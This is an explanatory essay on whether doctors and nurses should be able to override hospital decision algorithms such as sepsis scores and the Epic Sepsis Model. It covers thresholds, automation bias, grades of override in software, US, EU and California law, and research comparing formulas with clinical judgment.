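# Should Practitioners Be Able to Override Hospital Algorithms?

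## What hospital algorithms do and what it means to override them

A hospital algorithm is a fixed procedure, anything from a paper flowchart to a machine-learning model, that uses data about patients or the hospital to flag illness, recommend treatment, score or rank patients, or plan the use of staff and beds. A practitioner, meaning a licensed doctor, nurse or other health professional who treats patients, overrides the algorithm by acting against its output in a particular case. Many of these algorithms are made by people at national bodies, hospital networks or software companies who will never meet the patient. When the algorithm and the practitioner disagree, some people would give the practitioner the last word and some would make the algorithm binding, while others would have each hospital adapt the algorithm to its own patients and ways of working.

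The dispute often depends on practical details, such as who picked the cut-off and what a nurse sees on the screen when she disagrees with the algorithm. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a good example because hospitals look for it with flowcharts, points scores and machine learning.

### Four kinds of algorithm

The simplest kind is a flowchart or written guideline. One example is *Suspected sepsis*, a one-page diagram from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England. It sets out what hospital staff should do for a patient aged 16 or over who may have sepsis. Staff start from a score for how unwell the patient is. A score of 7 or more means high risk and antibiotics within one hour. A score of 5 or 6 means moderate risk and a three-hour limit, and a score of 1 to 4 means low risk and a six-hour limit. The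 diagram also asks staff to use their judgement before treatment. If they see another cause for concern, they consider raising the risk level. If a single measurement accounts for 3 points and a medical review attributes that to the infection, they raise it by at least one level, a decision reserved for a clinician at least as senior as a second-year doctor. These steps can only raise the risk level, although NICE does ask staff to interpret the score in light of the patient's other illnesses.

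The score at the top of that diagram, NEWS2, is also an algorithm. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, published this second version of the National Early Warning Score in 2017. A nurse takes six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature), gives each one points for how far it is from normal, and adds 2 if the patient needs extra oxygen. The sum is simple enough for anyone to check by hand. New confusion scores 3, so a newly confused patient who needs oxygen scores 5 even if every other reading is normal, which is enough to trigger an urgent review. A total of 7 should prompt an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

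That is not true of a machine-learning alert, which depends on a formula that a computer has fitted to past patients' records. The best-known example comes from Epic, a company whose record systems held 42% of the American acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data including age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, as Dutta, McMurry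 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Planning algorithms allocate staff, beds and operating-theatre time. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that American health systems use such tools to manage the logistics of operating rooms and transfers to intensive care, and that newer systems could reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input. A program might, for example, estimate the length of each operation from past ones and fill the next day's theatre list. If a surgeon knows that one patient's scar tissue will double the operating time and overrides the program by insisting on a longer slot, another patient loses a place. Overriding a plan nearly always affects other people as well as the patient, unlike overriding a sepsis alert, which mainly affects the patient.

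### Thresholds, false alarms and missed cases

Someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the algorithm raises an alert or recommends an action. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the illness. A missed case is a patient who has the illness but scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but produces more false alarms.

Dutta and colleagues ran the Epic model silently, with the scores hidden from staff, on 198,494 patient visits at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital network based in Boston. For every 1,000 visits, about 29 patients had sepsis. With the threshold at 9, the model flagged about 24 of them and missed 5. It also flagged about 187 patients who did not have sepsis, so about one flagged patient in nine was a true case. Whether catching those 24 cases justifies the false alarms depends on what follows an alert, since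 a second look at the patient is a much smaller burden than an unneeded course of antibiotics.

The same threshold can mean quite different things at different hospitals. Wong and colleagues followed the model at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those thresholds were false alarms. The share of missed cases is probably less certain than it looks, because the researchers identified sepsis from records of cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treated for sepsis could not count as a case.

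Practitioners also make mistakes in using an algorithm's output. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates two forms: acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it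 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The numbers do not carry over to a working hospital, because the product did not exist and the researchers chose the error rate, but the second drop strongly suggests that experience does not fully protect against automation bias.

Staff can override an alert as thoughtlessly as they can follow one. After enough false alarms, they may start dismissing alerts automatically and miss the true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for some medication alerts.

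### Who sets the rule, and who can change it

Some rules are national. The Royal College of Physicians wants NEWS2's scoring and alert thresholds to remain unaltered wherever a hospital builds them into its software, so a hospital that thinks a trigger of 5 is too low for its wards may not raise it to 6. OCB Media, which runs the online training for the score, tells staff that an adapted chart can no longer use the name. The College decides whether to change the thresholds, and it last revised the score in 2017 after collecting users' comments. Hospitals decide who responds to each trigger, how senior that person is and where the patient goes next, provided the response matches the College's recommendations. England's alert for acute kidney injury is also a national rule. Legislatures can set rules too. North Carolina limits opioid prescriptions by law, and a hospital administrator interviewed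 for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* described putting alerts into the record system "so they cannot prescribe for more than that". Doctors there who think the limit is wrong for their patients would have to ask the state to change it.

With a commercial model, the vendor and the customer each control part of it. Epic fixed the structure, inputs and learning settings of the model at Mass General Brigham. The hospital network matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits. A doctor at one of its nine hospitals who suspects that an input is misleading therefore needs Epic to change it, but can ask the network to retrain the model on newer patients. Customers also choose when to move to a new version. More than 100 organisations were still running version 1 of the sepsis model in August 2025, nearly three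 years after Epic released its replacement.

The hospital usually controls the alert's threshold, who receives the alert, how long it stays silent after firing, and what staff must do about it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found version 1 in use at thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. A few large hospitals write their own algorithms. Scientific American reports that a wound-care nurse at Mount Sinai in New York proposed a tool to predict which patients will develop bedsores, and that she now trains her colleagues to use it. The people who can change that tool work for the same organisation as the nurses who rely on it.

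### Five grades of overridability

How far a practitioner can depart from an algorithm's output depends heavily on how the hospital has built that output into its software. In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a hip operation. At three in the morning his sepsis score passes the threshold, and the algorithm recommends blood cultures, antibiotics and fluid. His nurse sees that he is in pain and has had no painkillers since the evening, which would explain his fast pulse. The doctor on call is covering four wards.

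If the output is only **advice**, the score appears in a column of the ward list. The nurse can give the painkillers and check him again in an hour without ever looking at the score. The doctor may never hear about it, and neither of them leaves a record of disagreeing with it.

An **alert** interrupts staff by opening a window over the patient's chart. The nurse closes it with a click, then decides whether to treat the pain or ring the doctor, who remains free to prescribe nothing. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined an interruptive alert in two children's emergency departments, where a window on the nurse's screen prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team meeting about the child.

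With a **soft stop**, the nurse cannot close the window until she pages the doctor or picks a reason from a list, in this case pain. The doctor sees the same window on opening the chart and must sign the sepsis orders or give a reason for declining. Both can still do what they think is right, though responding takes a few seconds. The hospital gets an override log, a record of which outputs staff overrode, who overrode them and the reason they gave.

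A **hard stop needing a second person** means that no one can override the algorithm alone. The nurse can only call the doctor, who can start the antibiotics at once but needs a senior colleague's agreement to decline them. In other hospital settings the second person might be a pharmacist or a medical specialist, the examples that *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives. At three in the morning the senior colleague may be in theatre, so it may take the doctor half an hour to disagree with the algorithm, compared with a moment to agree.

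At the last grade there is **no override**. The software places orders itself, and nobody on the ward can cancel them. The doctor can call whoever runs the system. The nurse can still refuse to give the drug while the order is active, on her own professional responsibility, because the software cannot give it itself. A prohibition is much easier to make absolute than an order. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of systems that had removed a test or other order from the doctor's ordering menu, so the doctor could not select it on screen.

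Published studies use these labels inconsistently. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues define a hard stop as an alert that prevents an action altogether or lets it proceed only when a third party overrides the block. This definition covers the last two grades. The North Carolina study uses "hard-stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which is closer to a soft stop as defined here. It also lists pre-filled defaults, such as an order form that already reads three, five or seven days of opioids. Anyone comparing trials of hard stops has to check what the software blocked.

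### One patient or every patient

An override applies to one case and does not change the underlying rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to make staff verify a patient's home medication on admission to hospital, but it also fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. That clinician can correctly dismiss it, but it will keep appearing for others until someone with authority over the software edits the rule. At UC Davis Health in California, nurses could discount individual alerts from BioButton, a chest-worn sensor for vital signs, but the alerts stopped only when the hospital gave up the device after a pilot of about a year. A nurse there told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led nowhere, and the hospital said that they offered no clear advantage over its existing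 monitors.

Formal permission to override an algorithm is often broad, but it is also different from being able to do it. NICE's *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025) states that applying its recommendations "is not mandatory" and that the guideline does not replace the duty to decide what suits the individual patient. The Royal College of Physicians says a professional's concern "should always override" NEWS2 when that professional thinks care needs to be escalated. This recommendation allows professionals to do more than the score calls for, but it doesn't give them the same permission to do less.

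Adam Hart, a nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American that he once refused to follow a sepsis alert. The alert had flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. This is one nurse's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But if the hospital described its policy accurately, Hart was already allowed to override the alert, and he still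 needed the courage to defy a superior and a doctor nearby who could order a different treatment.

*The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) describes the same gap in organisations generally, where people fail to override because they are afraid to or because the organisation's procedures prevent it. Its hospital example is a sepsis tool at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The people who had learned to use it were mainly nurses, so when it flagged a patient a nurse had to tell a doctor to act, and several nurses reported being afraid to do so. Procedure can also limit which part of an output staff may disregard. An intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and that hospital policy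 requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser says that decisions remain with the care team. Both statements can be true, since a nurse who is free to reject an alert's conclusion may still have to leave another patient to check it.

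## The case for letting practitioners override

People who want practitioners to have the final say mostly accept that hospitals will use algorithms. They want whoever is treating the patient to be able to act against the output, quickly enough to matter and without punishment. Nurses have organised around this demand more than anyone else. According to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union has more than 225,000 members across the United States, and its Californian arm, the California Nurses Association, sponsored two bills on the subject in 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, traces the union's position to 2004, when Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in California brought in an electronic record system with Epic. Nurses objected to software making decisions that staff used to make, such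 as when to discharge a patient. The union does not reject AI outright, but it wants hospitals to cover shortages by hiring more nurses instead of buying software, so it has an interest in protecting jobs as well as patients.

The World Health Organization (WHO) reaches a similar position from medical ethics. In guidance quoted in Mussie's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), it states that humans "should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". Mussie argues that full control requires practitioners to be able to interpret an output, question it and, where necessary, override it, not just formally sign off on it. A doctor who has reasons to doubt a recommendation but defers to it because the hospital treats it as objective has lost control in this sense, even if the software has an override button.

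### Knowledge that is not in the data

An algorithm can use only recorded information that its designers chose as an input. A practitioner can also see the patient, talk to the family and remember how the patient looked yesterday. Sometimes this extra information changes which treatment is right, and nobody can retrain the model in time to account for it, so the practitioner needs permission to act on it. Adam Hart, for instance, refused to give fluids because he had seen a dialysis catheter. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, told Mills Rodrigo that AI cannot match a nurse at "looking at a situation critically, individualizing the care".

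The information an algorithm lacks can be social as well as physical. Mussie describes research in Ethiopia in which staff treating drug-resistant tuberculosis spoke of family-like relationships with their patients and adapted treatment protocols to the patients' circumstances. In another study, of older patients, religious commitments shaped decisions, and the family's view could outweigh both the patient's preference and the practitioner's recommendation. A model that predicts survival would not normally include any of this as an input. The recorded facts may also mislead, because developers often train systems on data that represent African patients poorly. These studies show that practitioners adjust care to things outside the record, but they don't show that patients did better as a result.

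The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, describes a well-known case in which a hospital trained models on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Asthmatics were in fact less likely to die of pneumonia, but this was because hospitals considered them so vulnerable that they automatically gave them extra care. Almost any doctor would know that. However, the hospital found the error during testing, before a practitioner had to override anything, so the example supports testing models before use at least as strongly as it supports overrides.

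The argument establishes that practitioners sometimes have relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks, but not that their overrides are better on the whole than the outputs they replace. A doctor can also give too much weight to a hunch or to the last patient whose treatment went wrong. Only comparisons of actual decisions can show whether overrides are more often improvements or mistakes.

### Responsibility without authority

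The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed human being may practise medicine under California law. That person must meet the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances. If a doctor gives a harmful treatment that software recommended, the main question is still whether a careful doctor would have given it.

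If the hospital makes the recommendation binding, the doctor still holds the licence and may still face the lawsuit, but somebody else has made the decision. That is unfair to the doctor, and it is risky for the patient because the person with the strongest duty to prevent a mistake no longer has the power to do so. Mussie worries most about under-resourced hospitals, where following the algorithm's output can easily become the norm and practitioners end up answering for reasoning they neither wrote nor fully controlled.

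The authority to override an algorithm is not much use to practitioners without information about its recommendation. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from a technology services company, points out that it is hard to hold clinicians accountable for a defect deep inside an AI system unless they can see how confident the system is in its recommendation. A nurse who sees only a sepsis score of 60 can override it, but she has little basis for deciding whether she should.

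A hospital could also bring responsibility and authority back together by making an algorithm binding and accepting full liability for what follows. That could satisfy someone convinced by the argument about fairness, so the argument does not by itself show that practitioners should be able to override. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* proposes dividing responsibility instead. Developers would answer for the design and their claims about performance, hospitals for local validation and training, and clinicians for checking outputs in proportion to the risk and documenting when they follow or override them. The same article cites a November 2025 WHO survey of Europe in which only four countries had liability standards for errors by AI systems. As long as courts might blame the practitioner, she has good reason to want control over the decision.

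### The last safeguard

A wrong output usually harms a patient only when somebody acts on it. Designers, testers and the hospital's software team can catch the error earlier, but the practitioner is normally the last person who can. If she cannot override the algorithm, every error the others missed reaches the patient. In the National Nurses United release, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" and said they catch errors every day, though the release gives no figures.

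This safeguard also matters when the software gives no alert. Cognizant cites an outside test in which the Epic Sepsis Model failed to detect 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Those patients depend on a nurse to call a doctor despite a low score.

Automation bias is the obvious difficulty, because a practitioner who trusts a wrong output will not override it. Mia Bonta, the California assembly member who wrote AB 1979, accepts this in a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis. She cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model, and concludes that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The study suggests that hospitals should test the software rather than rely on practitioners to catch its errors. It is much weaker evidence for removing the override,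 since nobody could have corrected the biased model's outputs if they had been binding.

Practitioners can also override correct recommendations. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Practitioners override 60 of the wrong ones, but they also override 90 of the 900 correct ones, so the hospital ends up with 130 wrong decisions instead of 100. Overrides are still well worth having if the 60 errors would have killed patients and the 90 mistaken overrides only delayed a blood test. Their value depends on how often practitioners are wrong when they override and how serious each kind of mistake is.

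### The Right to Override Act

A law can protect overriding by giving practitioners a right they can enforce themselves, or by giving hospitals a duty that a regulator enforces. A nurse like Hart could use such a right to bring a claim if his employer punished him, but if the hospital had only a duty, he would have to hope that the regulator acted.

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, would create both. Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced it on 9 October 2025, with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut as co-sponsor. Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025) claims that health workers often cannot override AI decisions or can face sanctions for doing so. It gives no figures, but has endorsements from National Nurses United and two other unions.

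The bill would require hospitals, health plans and other employers of health professionals to adopt a written policy barring software from replacing a practitioner's independent judgment. The policy would also let practitioners promptly override an output whenever they judged that appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would have to train staff in how to use the software, how it was developed, where it might be biased, and when and how to override it.

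Each employer would also need a committee on these systems, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least quarterly and report its findings. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but would not have to adopt them.

The bill also restricts override data, its term for records of who followed or departed from an algorithm's output. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named practitioner, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. The bill makes exceptions for telling a patient about a decision in her care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. Hospitals could still review how well the algorithm performs. The restriction makes sense if managers might rank nurses by override rate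 and put pressure on those at the top. But the same kind of data might reveal a doctor whose overrides keep harming patients. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear how freely a hospital's own safety reviewers could use the data.

The practitioner's right is in the part on employment, under which an employer could not fire her, discipline her, give her a worse schedule, deny her a promotion or revoke her admitting privileges for an override that followed the required policy. If it did, she could complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. She could also sue in federal court for lost pay and other damages, including $5,000 to $20,000 per violation, and the judge could reinstate her while the case went on. An arbitration agreement she signed before the dispute would not stop her from suing.

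A doctor who overrode an algorithm would get no protection from malpractice claims, so she could still lose in court if she overrode it wrongly and harmed a patient. This fits the argument from responsibility, since she would have both the authority and the liability.

The published text shows that the bill was referred to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day Markey introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

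### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. The article requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, but a manufacturer would probably struggle to reconcile it with software at the last grade of overridability, where nobody on the ward can cancel an order.

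Article 26, as Cognizant summarises it, requires hospitals to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives a bedside nurse a personal right to override the system. The hospital decides who has oversight, and if it chooses a senior doctor, a nurse who disagrees with the output may still have to find that doctor to get it overridden.

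None of this applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, a year after the original deadline, applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### California's AB 1979 and the dispute over its breadth

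California has gone further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a law firm's summary, when an AI system informs a patient's care, the hospital, clinic or doctor's office must take reasonable steps to preserve the practitioner's ability to use independent professional judgment. It may not let AI alone perform a clinical task that the law reserves for a licensed person, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such a task.

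This is a duty on the hospital. The enforcement powers that Sheppard lists belong to licensing boards, and none of them lets a nurse bring her own claim. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, Pitts and Hennessy (2026) likewise read the state's new laws to mean that hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, "will answer for how AI behaves at the bedside".

The bill was much stricter at first. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March draft, and later analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Medical Board of California show how legislators softened it.

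| Version in 2026 | What the hospital had to do |
|---|---|
| March | Not use AI for any activity that requires professional judgment |
| Early April | Not use AI to replace professional judgment |
| Late April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the system's output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment before approving a decision based on it |
| July | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment |

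A coalition of hospitals, health plans, doctors' groups and others attacked the early April version of the bill. They agreed that AI should support practitioners but wrote that the wording was so vague that it would lead to "an effective ban on the use of AI in health care". The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also opposed the bill, even though it would have protected doctors' judgment. It argued that hospitals would have to stop using tools for assessing patients and predicting deterioration, even under a doctor's direct supervision, and that the bill would mean losing tools that improve accuracy and cut paperwork. The Medical Board of California expected its own costs to be small unless it had to seek a court injunction.

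The privacy committee responded by dropping the ban and requiring that no decision rest on the output alone. By July that rule was also gone. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies still complained that the definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used.

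Legislators also narrowed the definition. The July draft covered any automated system built on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that informed patient care. The signed law covers AI systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, and excludes appointment booking and payments. A paper flowchart or a score a nurse adds up by hand is very unlikely to qualify. The U.S. Senate bill is broader. It includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so it would probably cover a sepsis protocol in a hospital's software.

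These changes answered much of the objection about breadth, but they also weakened the protection. Under the late April version, a hospital would have been breaking the law if a doctor approved every recommendation without reading it, because nobody was exercising judgment. Under the signed version, the hospital can reply that the doctor was always able to exercise judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the law as requiring steps to ensure that practitioners exercise judgment, which would be stricter, but both Sheppard and the California Hospital Association describe a duty to preserve practitioners' ability to do so.

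### The veto of AB 2575

The nurses' other bill, AB 2575, would have given practitioners a right of their own. According to a summary for the California Legislature, an early draft authorised workers to override an algorithm's output when they judged it appropriate for the patient. The June 2026 text, in the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), no longer did so directly. It declared that workers who treat patients should be free to use their professional judgment, and it barred employers from retaliating against them solely for overriding or relying on an output. Workers could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law.

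Legislators had also reduced what hospitals had to tell staff. Earlier wording required hospitals to give staff written details of a new system, including a notice that they could override it, at least 90 days before its first use. The June text let staff request a list of the systems in use and a summary of how each one worked, and it dropped the notice about overriding.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a state licensing board, recorded a concern in April that the bill's ban on retaliation could free employees from professional accountability and put all of it on the employer. Legislators then amended the bill to protect workers only from retaliation based "solely" on the override or reliance, and to confirm that they still had to meet the standard of care.

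Newsom vetoed the bill despite the amendment, on the same day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he considered the "solely based on" test impractical. The test is hard to apply because a hospital that wants to punish a nurse for an override can usually find a second reason, such as late paperwork. He also objected that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The U.S. Senate bill partly avoids this difficulty by protecting an override that the practitioner judged appropriate at the time. The Department of Labor would have less need to decide whether the override was good medicine, although an employer could still dispute whether the practitioner had made that judgment.

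AB 2575 would also have changed who pays when software harms a patient. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains. But a vendor can still blame the practitioner. Suppose a sepsis model wrongly recommends fluids, a nurse gives them and the patient dies. The vendor might argue that her failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event important enough to end the vendor's liability. The nurses' claim to be the last line of defence makes that argument easier, because the vendor can agree and say that the nurse failed in that role.

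AB 2575 would have taken this defence away from everyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including hospitals. These defendants could still have presented evidence that the nurse shared the fault, so a jury could have divided the blame. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom's veto message did not discuss this part of the bill, so nobody knows whether he would accept it on its own.

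Unions were pleased with the session overall. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that they won seven of the nine AI bills they had backed, and Reding called it "a historic day in California". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said there was still work to do on AI in health care. Another of the new laws, SB 947, may help a little. Holland & Knight explain that from July 2027 an employer may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone. A hospital could not fire a nurse simply because a program had scored her override rate as too high, but SB 947 would not stop a supervisor from disciplining her for an override the supervisor saw her make.

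## The case for algorithms that bind

American nurses' unions sought laws to protect practitioners' judgment from software. People who would make overrides rare, difficult or impossible doubt that this judgment is worth protecting. They point out that simple formulas have a long record of predicting at least as well as trained professionals, and that two practitioners often treat the same illness differently. They also argue that when a treatment is scarce, an exception for one patient harms another. The first two arguments mostly support strong defaults, and only the argument from scarcity comes close to justifying a rule that no practitioner can override alone.

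### Formulas against professionals

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of using information about a person to make a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as thinking a case over informally, sometimes with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so every hospital algorithm is mechanical. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on questions such as who would finish a training course, break parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

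By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Science*, there were nearly 100 such studies, and the result had hardly changed. One of their examples is similar to letting practitioners override an algorithm. Leli and Filskov had tested a rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. It identified 83% of new cases correctly, while experienced clinicians working from the same tests identified 58%. When the researchers also gave the clinicians the rule's answer, which they were free to reject, they reached 75%, still less than if they had always followed the rule.

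The fullest review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The rest were near ties, which still favour the formula because it costs little to use and gives the same answer at any hour.

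Reviews of this research suggest that people are good at collecting information but much less good at combining it into one judgment. If so, a nurse's observation may be worth more as an input to the algorithm than as a reason to adjust its output. NEWS2 already treats new confusion this way. A nurse judges whether the patient is newly confused, and the score fixes how much that counts.

This research is good evidence for showing practitioners a tested formula's answer and expecting them to justify departing from it, but weaker evidence for removing their choice. Most of the studies compared a formula with an unaided person, whereas a hospital has to choose between a formula alone and a formula that a person can reject. The studies also dealt mainly with forecasts, and a correct forecast that a patient will get worse is not enough to decide whether to give her fluids. Finally, the formulas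 had usually already worked well on people like those in the test. A hospital buying a formula can't assume that it has been tested on patients like its own. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different hospitals.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can leave out something obvious, and he gave the standard example. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, and anyone sensible would set its prediction aside.

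A broken leg makes a good exception because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly changes the outcome. Meehl thought that most exceptions clinicians claim to see are much less reliable and often depend on an interpretation of the patient that a colleague would not share. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that people who are free to depart from a formula do so too often and make more wrong corrections than right ones. They partly blamed poor feedback. A doctor who withholds a recommended antibiotic seldom finds out what would have happened with it, so a mistaken override can look like a success.

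The rarity of real exceptions makes the problem worse. Imagine that a formula is right for 980 patients in every 1,000 and wrong for the other 20, who are real exceptions. A skilled doctor spots 16 of the 20 but also wrongly overrides the formula for 5% of the ordinary patients, or 49 people. With the 4 exceptions she misses, that makes 53 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if she had always followed the formula. To break even, she would have to wrongly override the formula for fewer than 2% of the ordinary patients. This count treats every error as equally serious.

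This reasoning favours restricting the grounds for an override. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids would pass Meehl's test, because a dialysis catheter is visible to everyone in the room and bears directly on whether fluid is safe. A feeling that the patient "looks all right" would not pass. A hospital could apply this distinction by asking for a checkable fact at a soft stop. If the same fact keeps coming up, the designers could add it to the algorithm. The broken-leg example doesn't support a rule with no exceptions, because it shows that the equation is sometimes plainly wrong.

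A more mathematical worry concerns treatments with several steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a practitioner who follows the algorithm some of the time and otherwise does what she did before. They call the share of the time she follows it θ, so that

what actually happens = θ × the algorithm's policy + (1 − θ) × her usual policy.

They prove that even rare departures can make the mixture arbitrarily worse than either policy alone. In a hypothetical case, a hospital algorithm recommends a larger dose of insulin than usual, with a blood sugar check every hour. The ward usually gives a smaller dose and checks every four hours. Each plan is safe on its own, but a nurse who gives the larger dose and then checks only every four hours could miss a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

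The proof describes only what can happen in the worst case, and in some examples from the same model the mixture beats both policies. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet would have designers estimate how often staff will follow the advice and then choose the advice that works best at that rate. They do not propose banning overrides. For some protocols, it may also make sense to let practitioners reject the whole sequence but discourage them from rejecting single steps.

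### Different doctors, different care

Patients with the same illness often get different treatment depending on where they live or who is on duty. Researchers call this unwarranted variation when neither the patients' condition nor their wishes can explain it. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that the rate of tonsil removal differed more than tenfold between areas of Vermont, a gap that differences in the children's health are unlikely to explain. In British transplantation, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Utilisation Group* describes strong evidence of variation between units that affected patients' access to treatment and their outcomes. This was partly because some units had fewer resources and less access to new technology, which rules about decisions would not fix.

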